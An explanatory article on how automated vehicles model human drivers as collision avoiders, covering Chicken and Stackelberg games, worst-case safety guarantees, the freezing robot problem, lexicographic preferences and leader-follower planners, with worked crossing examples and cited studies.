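# Drivers Modelled as Rational Accident Avoiders, and the Robot Safety Guarantees That Rest on Them

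## Why a robot car needs a model of the other driver

An automated vehicle, or robot car, is a car in which software chooses the steering, throttle and brakes. On public roads, the software has to plan around the movements of cars that people drive. Engineers therefore give it driver models, which are sets of assumptions about what a human driver sees, wants and does. Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior*, sorted 200 of these models from the research literature. Some infer whether a driver is about to change lanes, and others estimate how skilled, tired or distracted the driver is.

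The accident-avoidance assumption is that a driver who can act to avoid a collision will do so, whatever else the driver wants. It lets a robot car make moves that would otherwise be too risky, such as pulling out ahead of an approaching car, and it lets the car's designers prove that no collision follows if the driver behaves as assumed.

### The crossing example

A robot car is waiting at a junction without traffic lights. It needs 4 seconds to clear the junction. A human driver on the crossing road is 50 metres away and approaching at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour).

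If the human holds that speed, their car reaches the junction after 50/15 = 3.3 seconds, while the robot is still in the way. If the human accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, the arrival time t solves 15t + 1.5t² = 50, which gives 2.6 seconds. A robot that guards against either possibility must wait, because it can cross safely only if the human brakes hard enough.

A robot car's sensors can measure another car's distance and speed, but not what its driver intends to do. Brown and colleagues divide the description of a driver into a physical state (position, orientation, speed) and an internal state (where the driver is headed, the driver's habits, the driver's own picture of the surroundings). Engineers can often model accurately how a car moves once they know what its driver does with the controls. It is harder to model how the driver's internal state leads to those actions.

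An *action* is what a driver or a robot does at one moment, usually a steering angle and an acceleration. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every situation that could arise. "Hold 15 metres per second whatever happens" is a policy, and so is "hold 15 metres per second unless a car enters the junction, and then brake". As long as the robot stays behind its line, the two policies produce the same motion, so the robot can't tell which one the approaching driver is following by watching the car. But if the robot enters the junction, only the first policy leads to a crash.

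### Two drivers as players in a game

The second of those policies depends on what the robot does, which should in turn depend on the policy. Game theory is the mathematics of this kind of mutual dependence. A game consists of players, the actions or policies open to each, and *payoffs*, which are numbers representing how much each player values each outcome.

At the junction each driver can go or yield. The table gives the payoffs to "me"; the game is symmetric, so swapping the roles gives the payoffs to "you".

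| | You go | You yield |
|---|---|---|
| **I go** | −1000 | 5 |
| **I yield** | 0 | −1 |

A crash is worth −1000 to each driver. Getting through first is worth 5, and letting the other car pass is worth 0. If both drivers stop and wait for each other, they lose a little time, which is worth −1. The figures are illustrative, and only their order matters for what follows. Game theorists call this the *game of Chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers race head-on and the one who swerves loses.

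A *best response* is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If you go, my best response is to yield, since 0 is better than −1000. If you yield, my best response is to go, since 5 is better than −1. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies (game theorists' word for policies), one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. "I go, you yield" is an equilibrium because I would drop from 5 to −1 by yielding, and you would drop from 0 to −1000 by going. "You go, I yield" is one for the same reason. Both cars waiting is not an equilibrium, because either driver would gain 6 by going. The crash is not one either, because either driver would gain 1000 by yielding.

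Neither of these equilibria contains a collision, which is encouraging. The difficulty is that there are two of them and each driver prefers a different one. If both drivers act on the equilibrium they like best, both go. (There is also an equilibrium in which both choose at random, and it leaves some chance of a crash.)

The order of moves can remove the ambiguity. In a *Stackelberg game*, one player, the leader, commits first, and the other, the follower, gives a best response. Suppose the robot leads. If it commits to going, the human's best response is to yield, and the robot gets 5. If it commits to yielding, the human goes, and the robot gets 0. The robot should therefore go. This result assumes that the human weighs a short delay against a crash and prefers the delay. A human who has not seen the robot cannot respond to its move, and the robot then drives into the path of a car travelling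 at 54 kilometres per hour.

In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Chicken is not zero-sum, since a crash is the worst outcome for both drivers, but engineers who build safety systems often treat traffic as if it were. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a predominant method in which the robot chooses its controls to avoid a collision while an imagined human opponent chooses theirs to cause one. Engineers don't have to believe that drivers behave this way to use the method. They assume the worst case because a robot that can escape a driver who is trying to hit it can escape any other driver in the same car.

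### What a safety guarantee states

A claim that a robot car is safe around humans has, when made precise, this form: *from these starting states, against every human policy in this set, no collision occurs*. Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, write it out for a robot and one human. A starting state, a robot policy and a human policy together fix a trajectory, the sequence of states that follows. A state is safe if the two cars are at least some fixed distance apart. The robot's policy passes if, for every starting state on the list and every human policy that meets the stated assumptions, the trajectory stays safe for ever. In symbols, with X₀ for the starting states and Π for the set of human policies,

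for all x₀ in X₀ and all π_H in Π: the trajectory from x₀ under π_R and π_H contains no collision.

The safety claim does not involve probabilities. If even one human policy in Π leads to a crash, the claim is false, no matter how few people drive that way. Policies outside Π don't affect the claim, even if they are common. The claim needs a list of starting states because a crash is sometimes unavoidable, as when the robot is driving fast towards a wall a metre away.

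A larger Π gives a stronger safety guarantee because it covers more drivers, but it can also leave the robot with fewer permitted moves. The robot may make a move only if no policy in Π would turn that move into a crash, so adding a policy to Π can remove permitted moves but cannot add any.

In the crossing example, suppose Π contains only drivers who hold 15 metres per second or slow down. In the 4 seconds the robot needs, such a driver covers at most 60 metres, so the robot may go whenever the nearest car is farther away than that. If Π also includes drivers who accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared, they can cover 15 × 4 + 1.5 × 16 = 84 metres, and the robot must wait for a gap of that length. If cars are 75 metres apart, a robot using the smaller Π can cross behind the next car, but one using the larger Π must wait until the traffic ends. It waits to guard against drivers who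 would have to reach 27 metres per second, nearly 100 kilometres per hour, at a junction with a car in it.

In practice, the sets of human behaviour that safety guarantees cover vary widely. *SHARP* (2021), a planning method for robots that work near people, aims to keep the robot and the human out of failure states, such as collisions, even if the human takes the worst available action. *SanDRA* (2025), in which a large language model helps choose a car's manoeuvres, has a guarantee that covers only behaviour of other vehicles that is consistent with the assumed traffic rules and modelling assumptions. Such a guarantee may not cover a driver who runs a red light.

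Strong safety guarantees can make a robot car very cautious. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a test scenario in which a robot car travelling at 10 metres per second approaches an intersection with dense cross traffic moving at 6 to 10 metres per second. The planner that guarded against worst-case behaviour stayed safe by braking early, yielding completely and waiting until the whole intersection had cleared.

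If Π grows far enough, even waiting stops being safe. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022), a review of ways to certify robot cars, considers the extreme case of dense traffic in which every other driver is trying to hit the robot. The robot would likely collide with another vehicle every few seconds. In the crossing example, the robot waiting at its line is safe only because the example tacitly assumes that the human stays in lane. A driver intent on ramming the robot could swerve into it. Inala and colleagues conclude that safety against a truly adversarial human is either impossible or would ruin performance, because the robot would have to keep a very large distance from everyone.

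A usable guarantee therefore excludes some behaviour. Control engineers specify what it covers in an operational design domain, the conditions and behavioural assumptions under which a system can be expected to operate safely. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) explains that for aircraft collision avoidance, this domain specifies how much thrust and what angle of attack each aircraft can apply. For a car among human drivers, physical limits like these permit far too much behaviour, so the assumptions have to be about the driver. Bajcsy and Fisac observe that where good models of people were lacking, the safest choice has been to make rigidly pessimistic assumptions, which have often made automation overcautious even in ordinary encounters.

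Inala and colleagues raise three objections to filling Π with the actions drivers have been observed to take: people in a laboratory may behave differently from people on a street, nobody can collect data from every setting, and even the best learned models make errors. Once a driver takes an action the model has left out, the proof no longer applies. Tian and colleagues accept that any human model used in place of the imagined opponent may be wrong, and that safety may be lost as a result. The pessimist's robot is also wrong about nearly everyone it meets, but its errors cause delay instead of crashes.

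### The freezing robot problem

Robots that move among pedestrians ran into this difficulty early. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called it the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planning software classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres. A feasible path usually still exists, and people in the same crowd are walking along such paths.

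Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that more precise forecasts of where pedestrians will be cannot solve the problem in general. Many researchers had worked on such forecasts because poor prediction seemed the obvious cause. A simple forecast of a pedestrian's position becomes less certain the further ahead it extends, and the areas where a dozen people might be soon cover the whole floor. Trautman's argument starts by assuming that the robot has perfect forecasts.

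Suppose a robot can predict exactly what path each of n people will take through a room. Its planner scores each route by its length plus penalties for collisions, and looks for the lowest score. If the n paths are fixed, the route has to fit in the floor space they leave free. In a room of a given size, that space shrinks as n rises, so the lowest available score rises. Uncertainty about the paths makes this worse, because each person then takes up a wider band of floor. Better forecasts do help in a sparse crowd, as Trautman grants, because there is enough room, but past some density they no longer help.

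The problem is that the robot treats its forecasts as fixed, as if people will do the same thing whatever it does. In fact, people adjust to one another and open gaps as they meet, which Trautman and Krause call joint collision avoidance. In Trautman's simplest case, a group walks shoulder to shoulder towards the robot. The robot predicts that each person will keep walking straight ahead, leaving no gap, so it goes the long way round people who were willing to let it through. In one run in a university cafeteria, the robot hit a wall while trying to keep clear of everyone.

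Trautman tested the remedy in that cafeteria, the Chandler dining hall at the California Institute of Technology, over 488 runs at busy hours. In crowds approaching one person per square metre, a planner that modelled people as cooperating did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, because sudden evasive swerves through a crowd are themselves dangerous. The evidence comes from one hall and from walking speed, where a misjudgement does little harm. *Frozone* (2020) likewise acknowledges that beyond a certain crowd density it is hard for a robot to avoid freezing completely unless people cooperate, although the navigation method it describes is designed to manage without cooperation in moderately dense crowds.

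A robot can easily make the same mistake at the junction. If it has been trained on thousands of approaching cars, it will predict that this one holds its speed, because cars on a clear road generally do. That prediction is accurate while the robot waits, but useless for deciding whether to go, because it leaves out how the driver would respond if the robot went. Tian and colleagues find this problem in safety systems that model the human as acting in isolation. If the planner tries to merge ahead of a human driver, the system blocks the merge because its model doesn't account for the driver reacting and making space.

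Assuming that everybody gives way would be just as wrong. Trautman considers a model in which the crowd reacts to whatever path the robot picks, and rejects it because it assumes the robot has full control over other people. Such a robot would be obnoxious and possibly dangerous. His own planner initially predicts that people will cooperate, but drops that prediction for a particular person as evidence mounts that they will not move aside.

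A robot can also freeze because other people have a model of it. Designers commonly program automated vehicles to yield to pedestrians without exception, and Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, point out that pedestrians then learn to step out every time. In the payoff table, the best response to a player who always yields is to go. Soni and Fox had 27 volunteers each make 20 crossings in front of a real but very slow vehicle that played a version of Chicken instead of always giving way. A passenger on board could cut the power at any moment, and did so three times in the 540 crossings. Each time, the volunteer said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would not have behaved so aggressively without that safeguard. Three cases are few, but they fit the table, since the volunteers went because they were confident that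 someone else would prevent the crash.

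## What it means for a driver to put avoiding a collision first

Anyone who says that drivers avoid accidents is making three claims, about preference, anticipation and ability. Drivers would rather be late than crash, they notice or expect a danger early enough to respond, and the brakes, road surface and remaining distance let them escape when they do respond. Only preference is a matter of rationality. A driver who wants above all to avoid a crash can still have one if low sun hides the danger.

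In the crossing example, suppose the robot pulls out while the human is 50 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second. To avoid a collision, the human must take at least 4 seconds to reach the junction. A driver who brakes immediately needs a gentle deceleration of only 1.25 metres per second squared. This rises to 2.2 after one second of inattention and to 5, which is hard braking, after two. After three seconds the junction is 5 metres away, and the driver would need more than 20, about twice what a good car can manage on a dry road. The penalty the driver assigns to a crash doesn't affect any of these figures.

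Inala and colleagues assume that a driver gives every unsafe state a reward of minus infinity, and they place no other limits on what the driver wants. This assumption covers only the driver's preferences, so accidents can still happen in the model if the driver fails to take an available safe course or the robot does something the driver did not anticipate.

### Three ways to write the preference

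The simplest way to model this priority is to give a crash a large but finite penalty, C. The driver weighs each outcome by its probability, and so accepts a crash risk of p whenever the gain from taking it is larger than about p × C. A higher C makes the driver more careful, but the driver would still take the risk for a large enough gain.

Setting the crash payoff to minus infinity removes that trade-off. Any option with a chance of a crash then has an expected payoff of minus infinity, so every option with no such chance beats it. But all risky options have the same expected payoff, so a driver who must choose between a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash and an even chance has no reason to choose the safer one.

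A lexicographic preference ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. The driver compares two options on the most important goal and looks at the next goal only if they tie. In *Lexicographic Descent*, Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) apply this to robot cars by giving each plan one score per rule, in order of importance. A score of zero means the plan keeps the rule, and a higher score means a worse violation. If the first score is the chance of a crash, a plan with a one-in-a-billion chance beats a plan with an even chance, however slow the safer plan is.

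No finite crash penalty, however large, always gives the same ranking as putting collision avoidance first. Suppose one plan has a crash probability lower than another's by d but takes one minute longer. A planner that adds up minutes of delay and W minutes per crash picks the safer plan only if W is greater than 1/d. Whatever W an engineer chooses, some pair of plans has a d smaller than 1/W, and the planner ranks that pair in the wrong order. Penlington and colleagues also point out that very large weights make the problem numerically unstable.

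They also cite a stronger result, which the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1954. No formula can turn a lexicographic ranking of two continuous quantities into a single number. Suppose such a formula existed for crash risk and delay. At each level of risk, "no delay" and "one minute's delay" would get different numbers, with a gap between them. The gaps for different levels of risk could not overlap, because every option at a lower risk ranks above every option at a higher one. Each gap would contain at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of risk. But risk can be any real number between 0 and 1, and there are more of those than there are fractions, so the formula cannot exist.

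### What each version does to the game of Chicken

The Chicken table in the previous section has an equilibrium in which both drivers choose at random. Suppose you go with probability p. If I go, I expect −1000p + 5(1 − p). If I yield, I expect 0 × p − 1 × (1 − p). I am willing to choose at random only if these are equal, which gives

6(1 − p) = 1000p, so p = 6/1006, or about 0.6%.

The game is symmetric, so my probability of going is also p. The probability that we both go is p², or about 3.6 in 100,000. At a junction with 10,000 such encounters a day, that would mean a crash roughly every three days.

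For a crash penalty C, the equation gives p = 6/(C + 6). If C is one million, each driver goes in about 6 encounters per million, and both go in about 36 per trillion, so the same junction would have a crash about once in 7,600 years. A finite penalty can therefore make crashes arbitrarily rare, but not impossible. It also makes the drivers wait for each other. Even at C = 1000, both yield in 98.8% of encounters, and each driver's average payoff is −0.99, which is worse than always letting the other car pass.

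This equilibrium shows what a finite penalty permits, but it is not a believable description of drivers. Your probability of going depends on my payoffs, because it must make me indifferent between going and not going. If I am late and getting through first becomes worth 50 to me instead of 5, the equilibrium requires *you* to go more often, about 4.9% of the time.

If avoiding a collision has absolute priority, whether expressed as a payoff of minus infinity for a collision or as a lexicographic ranking, the random equilibrium disappears. If there is any chance that you go, I yield, and if I am certain to yield, your best response is to go every time. The only equilibria left are the two in which exactly one of us yields. Neither risks a collision, so the priority gives no reason to prefer either one.

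Two drivers who both put avoiding a collision first can still both go if each is certain that the other will yield. Neither has compromised on safety, and whether they crash depends on how quickly they notice and how well they can brake.

### The problem of small risks

A driver who put minimising the chance of a crash above everything else would never drive, because every car journey carries some chance of a crash and staying at home carries almost none. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, raises the same problem for moral theories that put one consideration absolutely ahead of another. He argues that such theories have three ways to handle an action that only risks doing what they forbid, and that all three fail.

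One way to put avoiding a collision first is to forbid any action with a probability of collision above zero, but this forbids almost everything. Another is to forbid only actions that are certain to cause one, but hardly any are, so the priority almost never applies. The remaining way is to forbid actions whose probability of collision is above some threshold. Huemer objects that a threshold can permit each of two actions but forbid doing both. Suppose a driver's limit is one in a million, and two junctions each carry a risk of 0.6 in a million. Crossing either one is within the limit, but crossing both carries a risk of 1.2 in a million, which is over it.

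Ordinary expected-value reasoning does not resolve the problems with giving collision avoidance absolute priority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, such reasoning may be hard to reconcile with absolute constraints and may give implausible weight to small probabilities of extreme outcomes. A finite penalty for collisions avoids Huemer's paradox because the risks of two crossings add up, but avoiding a collision then no longer has absolute priority.

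The threshold is easier to defend as a description of drivers than as a rule for rational action. A driver model has to predict what someone does at one junction, and people may well judge each junction separately without adding up the risk over a year. Someone who makes 20,000 crossings a year, each with a 0.6 in a million chance of a crash, has about a 1.2% chance of crashing that year and may never have thought about it. The company that builds the robot has to add up the risk, because its cars will make the crossing millions of times. A limit of this kind means little unless someone states whether it applies to a manoeuvre, a journey or a whole fleet.

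Inala and colleagues instead model a driver who does not use probabilities. For each course of action, the driver considers the worst that could happen across a limited set of things the driver anticipates the robot might do. The driver may take any course that is safe against everything in that set. A driver on a clear road can therefore carry on, because the improbable ways to crash are outside the set.

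This answers the objection about never driving, but what counts as safe now depends on what the driver anticipates. Suppose the human approaching the junction thinks that the waiting robot might pull out at any moment. With one second to react and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the human needs 34 metres to stop from 15 metres per second. To be safe at every point, the human would have to slow to about 6.5 metres per second (23 kilometres per hour) by 10 metres from the junction, and traffic on main roads would have to slow like this at every side turning. If the human does not anticipate the robot pulling out, keeping up speed counts as safe, and a robot that pulls out at the last moment causes a crash without violating any assumption about the human's preferences. Inala and colleagues advise designers to err on the side of assuming that drivers anticipate too little.

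Their version also requires less than the word "rational" suggests, because the driver only has to choose a course that is safe against what they anticipate, not the best one. A driver who chooses partly at random among the safe courses still qualifies.

### Four difficult drivers

A driver in a hurry who knowingly accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a crash violates the strictest version of the priority. The same driver satisfies it if the threshold is at least one in a million, or if the driver does not consider the improbable event. With the payoffs in the Chicken table, a driver with a crash cost of just under 6 million would also accept that risk.

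This tolerance of remote risks matters less once the robot is in the junction and the driver has seen it, because the chance of a crash if the driver keeps going is then close to 1. The driver is choosing between a near-certain loss of C and a few seconds' delay, so even a modest C is enough to make them brake. The preference for avoiding a collision has to be absolute only if the designers want a proof that holds however much of a hurry the driver is in.

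A distracted driver may rank avoiding a collision above everything else and still not brake, because they are not considering the robot's move. This is true even if the driver assigns an infinite penalty to a collision. The robot would do better to sound its horn or wait than to rely on the driver's preference.

A fraudster who wants a light collision to claim on the insurance lacks this preference. Suppose that contact is worth 20 to this driver instead of −1000. Going is now worth 20 if the robot goes and 5 if it yields, while yielding is worth 0 or −1, so the fraudster goes in either case. If the robot commits to going first, the fraudster gets the collision they want. Most fraudsters presumably also want to survive, so they might still put avoiding a *serious* collision first. An assumption about collisions should therefore state how severe a contact must be to count as one.

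The last driver cannot avoid a collision and must either run into the back of a lorry or scrape a parked car. Scoring every collision as minus infinity doesn't settle the choice, because both options score the same. A lexicographic ranking can do worse if its top goal records only whether a collision happens, because the two options then tie and the driver chooses by the next goal. If that goal is to arrive on time, the driver picks whichever collision causes less delay. Penlington and colleagues avoid this when they give more severe collisions worse scores, because the driver then picks the milder one. Inala and colleagues, who use minus infinity, need a separate assumption about what a driver does when no course is safe.

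### Games of ordered preference

So far, each driver has had two actions and one goal below safety. Real drivers choose speed and steering from continuous ranges, and they have several goals, which different drivers may rank differently. In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Lee, Peters and Fridovich-Keil (2024) call interactions between such drivers games of ordered preference and develop a way to compute their equilibria.

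In the running example, an ambulance and a passenger car share a road. The ambulance ranks reaching its destination above obeying the speed limit, and the passenger car ranks these two goals the other way round. Both rank saving effort at the controls last. Each vehicle finds the plans that do best on its top goal, given the other vehicle's plan, then narrows these to the ones that do best on its next goal, and so on. In an equilibrium, neither vehicle can find a better plan by this procedure while the other keeps to its own.

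Lee and colleagues treat avoiding a collision as a hard constraint on both vehicles together, not as one of the ranked goals. At every time step, the two must stay at least a fixed distance apart. In one solution, the driver of the passenger car briefly breaks the speed limit to keep clear of the ambulance, even though obeying the limit is that driver's highest-ranked goal. The constraint works like an absolute priority that both drivers share, so any valid solution is free of collisions. The method can therefore show how drivers might settle everything else if they never collide, but it cannot test whether they avoid collisions.

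A computer cannot list every plan, so Lee and colleagues use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which are equations that hold at the best plan. Roughly, when they hold, no small permitted change would improve the plan, and a limit affects the choice only if the plan is right up against it. Starting with a vehicle's most important goal, the researchers replace the requirement that a plan be among the best for that goal with the corresponding equations. They then use these equations as constraints when searching for the best plan for the next goal, and repeat the step until one problem remains.

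A limit can have room to spare or exert pressure on the plan, but not both. Standard solvers handle this either-or condition badly, so Lee and colleagues let the product of room and pressure be slightly above zero, solve that easier problem, and use its solution as the starting point for a stricter version. They repeat this until the product is almost zero. The result is an approximate local equilibrium, in which no vehicle gains by changing its plan slightly.

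They tested the method in simulation on 100 starting positions for an ambulance and two passenger cars. The method found a solution in 94, and in the other six the three vehicles were almost in a straight line. They also ran a planner that adds up the goals with finite weights of 1, α and α². This planner found a solution every time, but on average it left the ambulance further from its destination. Raising α from 1 to 50 cut the average shortfall from 0.168 to 0.046, but at 50 the results varied so much from case to case that the remaining difference is hard to distinguish from zero. These results support the argument that finite weights are an unreliable substitute for a ranking, though the passenger cars did about equally well under both methods.

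In this method, each further goal at least doubles the number of variables for a vehicle, so the computation grows quickly. In *Breaking Exponential Complexity in Games of Ordered Preference*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2026) found a smaller set of equations that avoids the doubling. It keeps every true local equilibrium, but for most problems it can also admit false ones, so solutions need a further check. They prove that no false ones appear if the goals are quadratic and the constraints linear. That proof does not cover driving, because a minimum distance between two moving cars is not a linear constraint.

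de las Heras Molins, Roy-Almonacid and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference*, gain speed by letting the vehicles take turns. Each vehicle in turn finds its best plan while the others' plans stay fixed. It optimises its top goal, notes the score, and then optimises the next goal without letting that score get worse. The vehicles carry out only the first part of their plans before planning again, and each new round starts from the old plans shifted forward in time.

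With three ranked goals per vehicle, the earlier method took 2,676 seconds on average, about 45 minutes, and one round of turns took 0.32 seconds. With two goals, the times were 44.5 and 0.36 seconds. The accuracy is less certain. De las Heras Molins and colleagues found that one more round would change the plans very little, so the plans had nearly settled, but the result may not have been the equilibrium the slower method would find. In some cases the plans never settled completely, and the program stopped after a fixed number of rounds.

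Penlington and colleagues demonstrated another weakness of optimising one goal at a time, using a single robot car among recorded traffic. In 15 versions of a scene, another car cut in and joined a traffic jam ahead. A planner that handled its rules one at a time stayed behind the jam in all 15, although changing lane would have ranked higher. A planner that considered all the rules together, and gradually shrank the weights of the minor ones, changed lane in 14. It produced the better-ranked result in 13, and in the other two it broke the speed limit or ended up on the shoulder.

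The rankings affect how drivers behave. De las Heras Molins and colleagues simulated two cars and an ambulance twice, with the same road and starting positions but different rankings. With a ranking meant for highways, the cars preferred leaving their lane to braking hard, and one of them briefly left the road. With a ranking meant for towns, where pedestrians may be beside the road, both cars stayed on it. A robot that assumes the wrong ranking for the other driver will therefore predict the wrong manoeuvre, even if it correctly assumes that the driver wants to avoid a crash.

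None of these methods determines which driver goes first. Lee and colleagues solved each of their test games 20 times from different starting guesses, because a game can have several equilibria and the guess can determine which one the solver finds. Adding more goals does not help at the junction either. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) includes a theorem that when players rank goals they had previously left unranked against each other, the set of equilibria can shrink but gains no new members. In Chicken it does not shrink, because in both of the equilibria where one driver yields, either driver would do strictly worse by switching, and a new lowest-ranked goal cannot change that.

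## How expecting the other to brake settles who goes first

Drivers who both put avoiding a collision first are still left with two equilibria in Chicken. A robot can try to settle which one they end up in by moving first. In the crossing example, the argument for pulling out has four premises:

1. The approaching human puts avoiding a collision ahead of saving time.
2. The human sees that the robot has committed itself to crossing.
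3. The human can still brake in time.
4. The human believes that the robot will not stop or back out.

If all four hold, the human brakes and the robot crosses first.

The robot has to be very confident that these premises hold. If q is the probability that the human does not brake, then with the payoffs in the Chicken table, going is worthwhile only when 5(1 − q) is more than 1,000q, so q must be below about 0.5%. If four premises each held in 99% of encounters, independently of one another, all four would hold in only about 96%. Some of the failures would be harmless, because the robot could still stop. But if the crash penalty were one million instead of 1,000, the robot could accept a failure in only about five encounters per million.

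### Objections to the four premises

A driver who wants to avoid a collision may speed up and pass before the robot arrives instead of yielding. This is a poor option at the junction, because even a human who accelerates hard needs 2.6 seconds to get there, and the robot may already be in the way. On a motorway slip road it often works. The robot's designers can answer this objection to the first premise by having the robot claim priority only where braking is clearly the human's easiest way to avoid a collision.

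The second premise is doubtful because drivers see a robot's movements, not its plans. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) points out that a human can adapt to a robot's planned path only by observing it or predicting it exactly, which is hardly realistic more than a moment ahead. A robot can work around this by moving in small, visible steps and watching how the driver responds. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot car that inches forward at an intersection to find out whether it can go through. If the approaching car slows, that is evidence that its driver has seen the robot.

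Inching forward takes time, which is a problem for the third premise. Suppose the robot can still stop short of the human's lane during its first second of movement. During that second, the human has good reason to think that it might stop. The human then has about one second to see that the robot is committed and start braking comfortably, before the deceleration needed reaches 5 metres per second squared. If the human starts 55 metres away instead of 50, the deceleration needed after two seconds falls from 5 to 2.5. At 60 metres the human doesn't need to brake at all, so at this speed the argument matters only for a narrow range of gaps.

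The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. The human may reason that the robot's designers also put avoiding a collision first, so the robot will stop if the human keeps coming. One answer is that past a certain point the robot physically cannot stop before the lane, and the human can see this. But a robot with fast reactions and good brakes reaches that point later than a human driver would, which makes its commitment less convincing.

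### Planning with the robot as leader

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner that predicts how a human driver would respond to each plan the robot might carry out.

The human's best action depends on the robot's, which depends on the human's, so the planner's reasoning could become circular. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), which applies the approach to whole roads, describes the usual solution, in which the planner treats the encounter as a Stackelberg game with the robot as leader.

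Let x be the starting state, u_R the robot's controls over the planning period and u_H the human's. Each driver has a reward, R_R or R_H, that scores what happens. The planner solves two nested problems:

u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

The first line is the human's best response to a given robot plan. The second puts that response into the robot's own reward, so the robot's controls are the only thing left to choose. The computer starts with some candidate plan, works out the human's best response, and scores the pair. It then calculates how a small change to the plan would alter the score, adjusts the plan in the direction that helps, and repeats. A small change affects the score in two ways, directly and through the human's response:

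change in R_R = direct effect of u_R + (effect of u_H on R_R) × (effect of u_R on u_H*)

A made-up example shows the effect of the last term. Let e be the distance in metres that the robot has edged out, and v the human's speed in metres per second. Suppose the human's reward is −(v − 15)² − 2ev, so the human prefers to travel at 15 metres per second but dislikes passing a protruding car at speed. The human's best response is then v = 15 − e. Suppose the robot's reward is 14e − ev, which rewards progress and penalises being close to a fast car. If the robot assumes the human will hold 15 metres per second, it calculates a reward of 14e − 15e = −e and stays where it is. If it accounts for the human slowing down, it calculates 14e − (15 − e)e = e² − e, which is positive once it has edged out more than one metre and reaches 6 at three metres.

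In this example, a computer that starts from e = 0 and only makes small improvements never leaves the line, because the first half metre makes the score worse. It gets stuck at a *local optimum*, a plan that scores better than similar plans but not better than every alternative.

Sadigh and colleagues write the human's reward, R_H, as a weighted sum of features of the situation. They learn the weights from recorded driving by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which finds the reward that best explains what people did. The method assumes that a driver with weights w chooses controls with a probability proportional to exp(R_H), so better choices are more common but poor ones are possible. It then picks the weights under which the recorded driving is most probable. *Human-robot interaction for truck platooning using hierarchical dynamic games* (Stefansson, Fisac and colleagues, 2019) reuses the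 learned weights and lists features such as keeping to the lane, staying on the road, holding a target speed, using the controls gently and not being too near another vehicle.

Closeness to another vehicle is therefore one finite term among several, so the modelled driver has at most a large penalty for crashing and does not give avoiding a collision absolute priority. Ordinary recordings contain few near-crashes, so they provide little direct evidence of what a driver would do when a robot has just pulled out.

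The optimisation produced several manoeuvres that nobody had programmed as signals. The robot merged in front of a human to make them slow down, blocked two lanes so that the human moved to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the human would go first. The last manoeuvre shows that a robot acting as leader can also use its first move to give way clearly.

Sadigh and colleagues reported that their user study suggested the robot could cause the changes it planned for, but the evidence is thin. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) describe a study of this planner in which eight participants drove in a simulator with a view from above. The study compared how the robot dealt with attentive and distracted drivers in lane changes and at intersections. The analysis relied mostly on inspecting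 averaged paths by eye, and it systematically measured only coarse outcomes, such as whether the human yielded.

Scarì and colleagues ran a larger test of the same planner with ten pairs of people. Each participant drove 40 merges in virtual reality, half against the other participant and half against the robot. The researchers told participants that they would drive only against each other. Collisions occurred in about 1% of the merges between humans and 3% of those with the robot, but with so few crashes the difference was not statistically significant. Participants spent more time looking at the robot than at human drivers, and fewer felt safe at the end of a merge with it, including one who called its driving "aggressive, reckless".

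Thirteen of the twenty participants noticed that cars of certain colours, which were the robots, drove differently. Asked how they had reacted, seven said they became more cautious and five said they took the initiative, for instance by speeding up to get in front. The leader-follower argument predicts the first reaction but doesn't easily explain the second. The test doesn't establish how good the original planner was, because Scarì and colleagues had to change its model of the car's motion and choose new reward weights to fit their simulator.

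### Looking further ahead

Fisac and colleagues still assumed that the human responds to the robot, but they changed what the human responds to. In the 2016 method, the human treats the robot's whole plan as fixed and adapts to it. That is tolerable for a plan half a second long, but merging or overtaking takes several seconds, during which each driver can influence the other. Fisac and colleagues therefore split the work between two planners.

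The *strategic* planner plans five seconds ahead in half-second steps. At each step the robot acts, the human sees that action and responds, and both then choose again from the new state. The robot leads for only half a second at a time, so the human never has to guess a long plan. Realistic dynamics need eight numbers to describe the two cars, and solving the game with that many would take far too long. For a straight road, the researchers reduced these to three: the distance between the cars along the road, their difference in speed, and the robot's position across the road. They divided the ranges of these numbers into a grid of about 74,000 cells.

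The computer fills in the grid backwards from the end of the five seconds. For each cell and each robot action, it works out how probable each human response is, based on how attractive that response is to the human. It then picks the robot action with the best expected result and records that result as the cell's value. It moves one step earlier and repeats the calculation, using the recorded values as the worth of ending up in each cell. The finished table gives the long-term value of every situation, which the car can look up while driving.

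The *tactical* planner uses a realistic model of the car and looks only half a second ahead. It adds the strategic value of the state where its plan ends, so it can accept a small loss now to reach a better position. In the edging-out example, adding such a value would make it worthwhile for the planner to go past the first metre.

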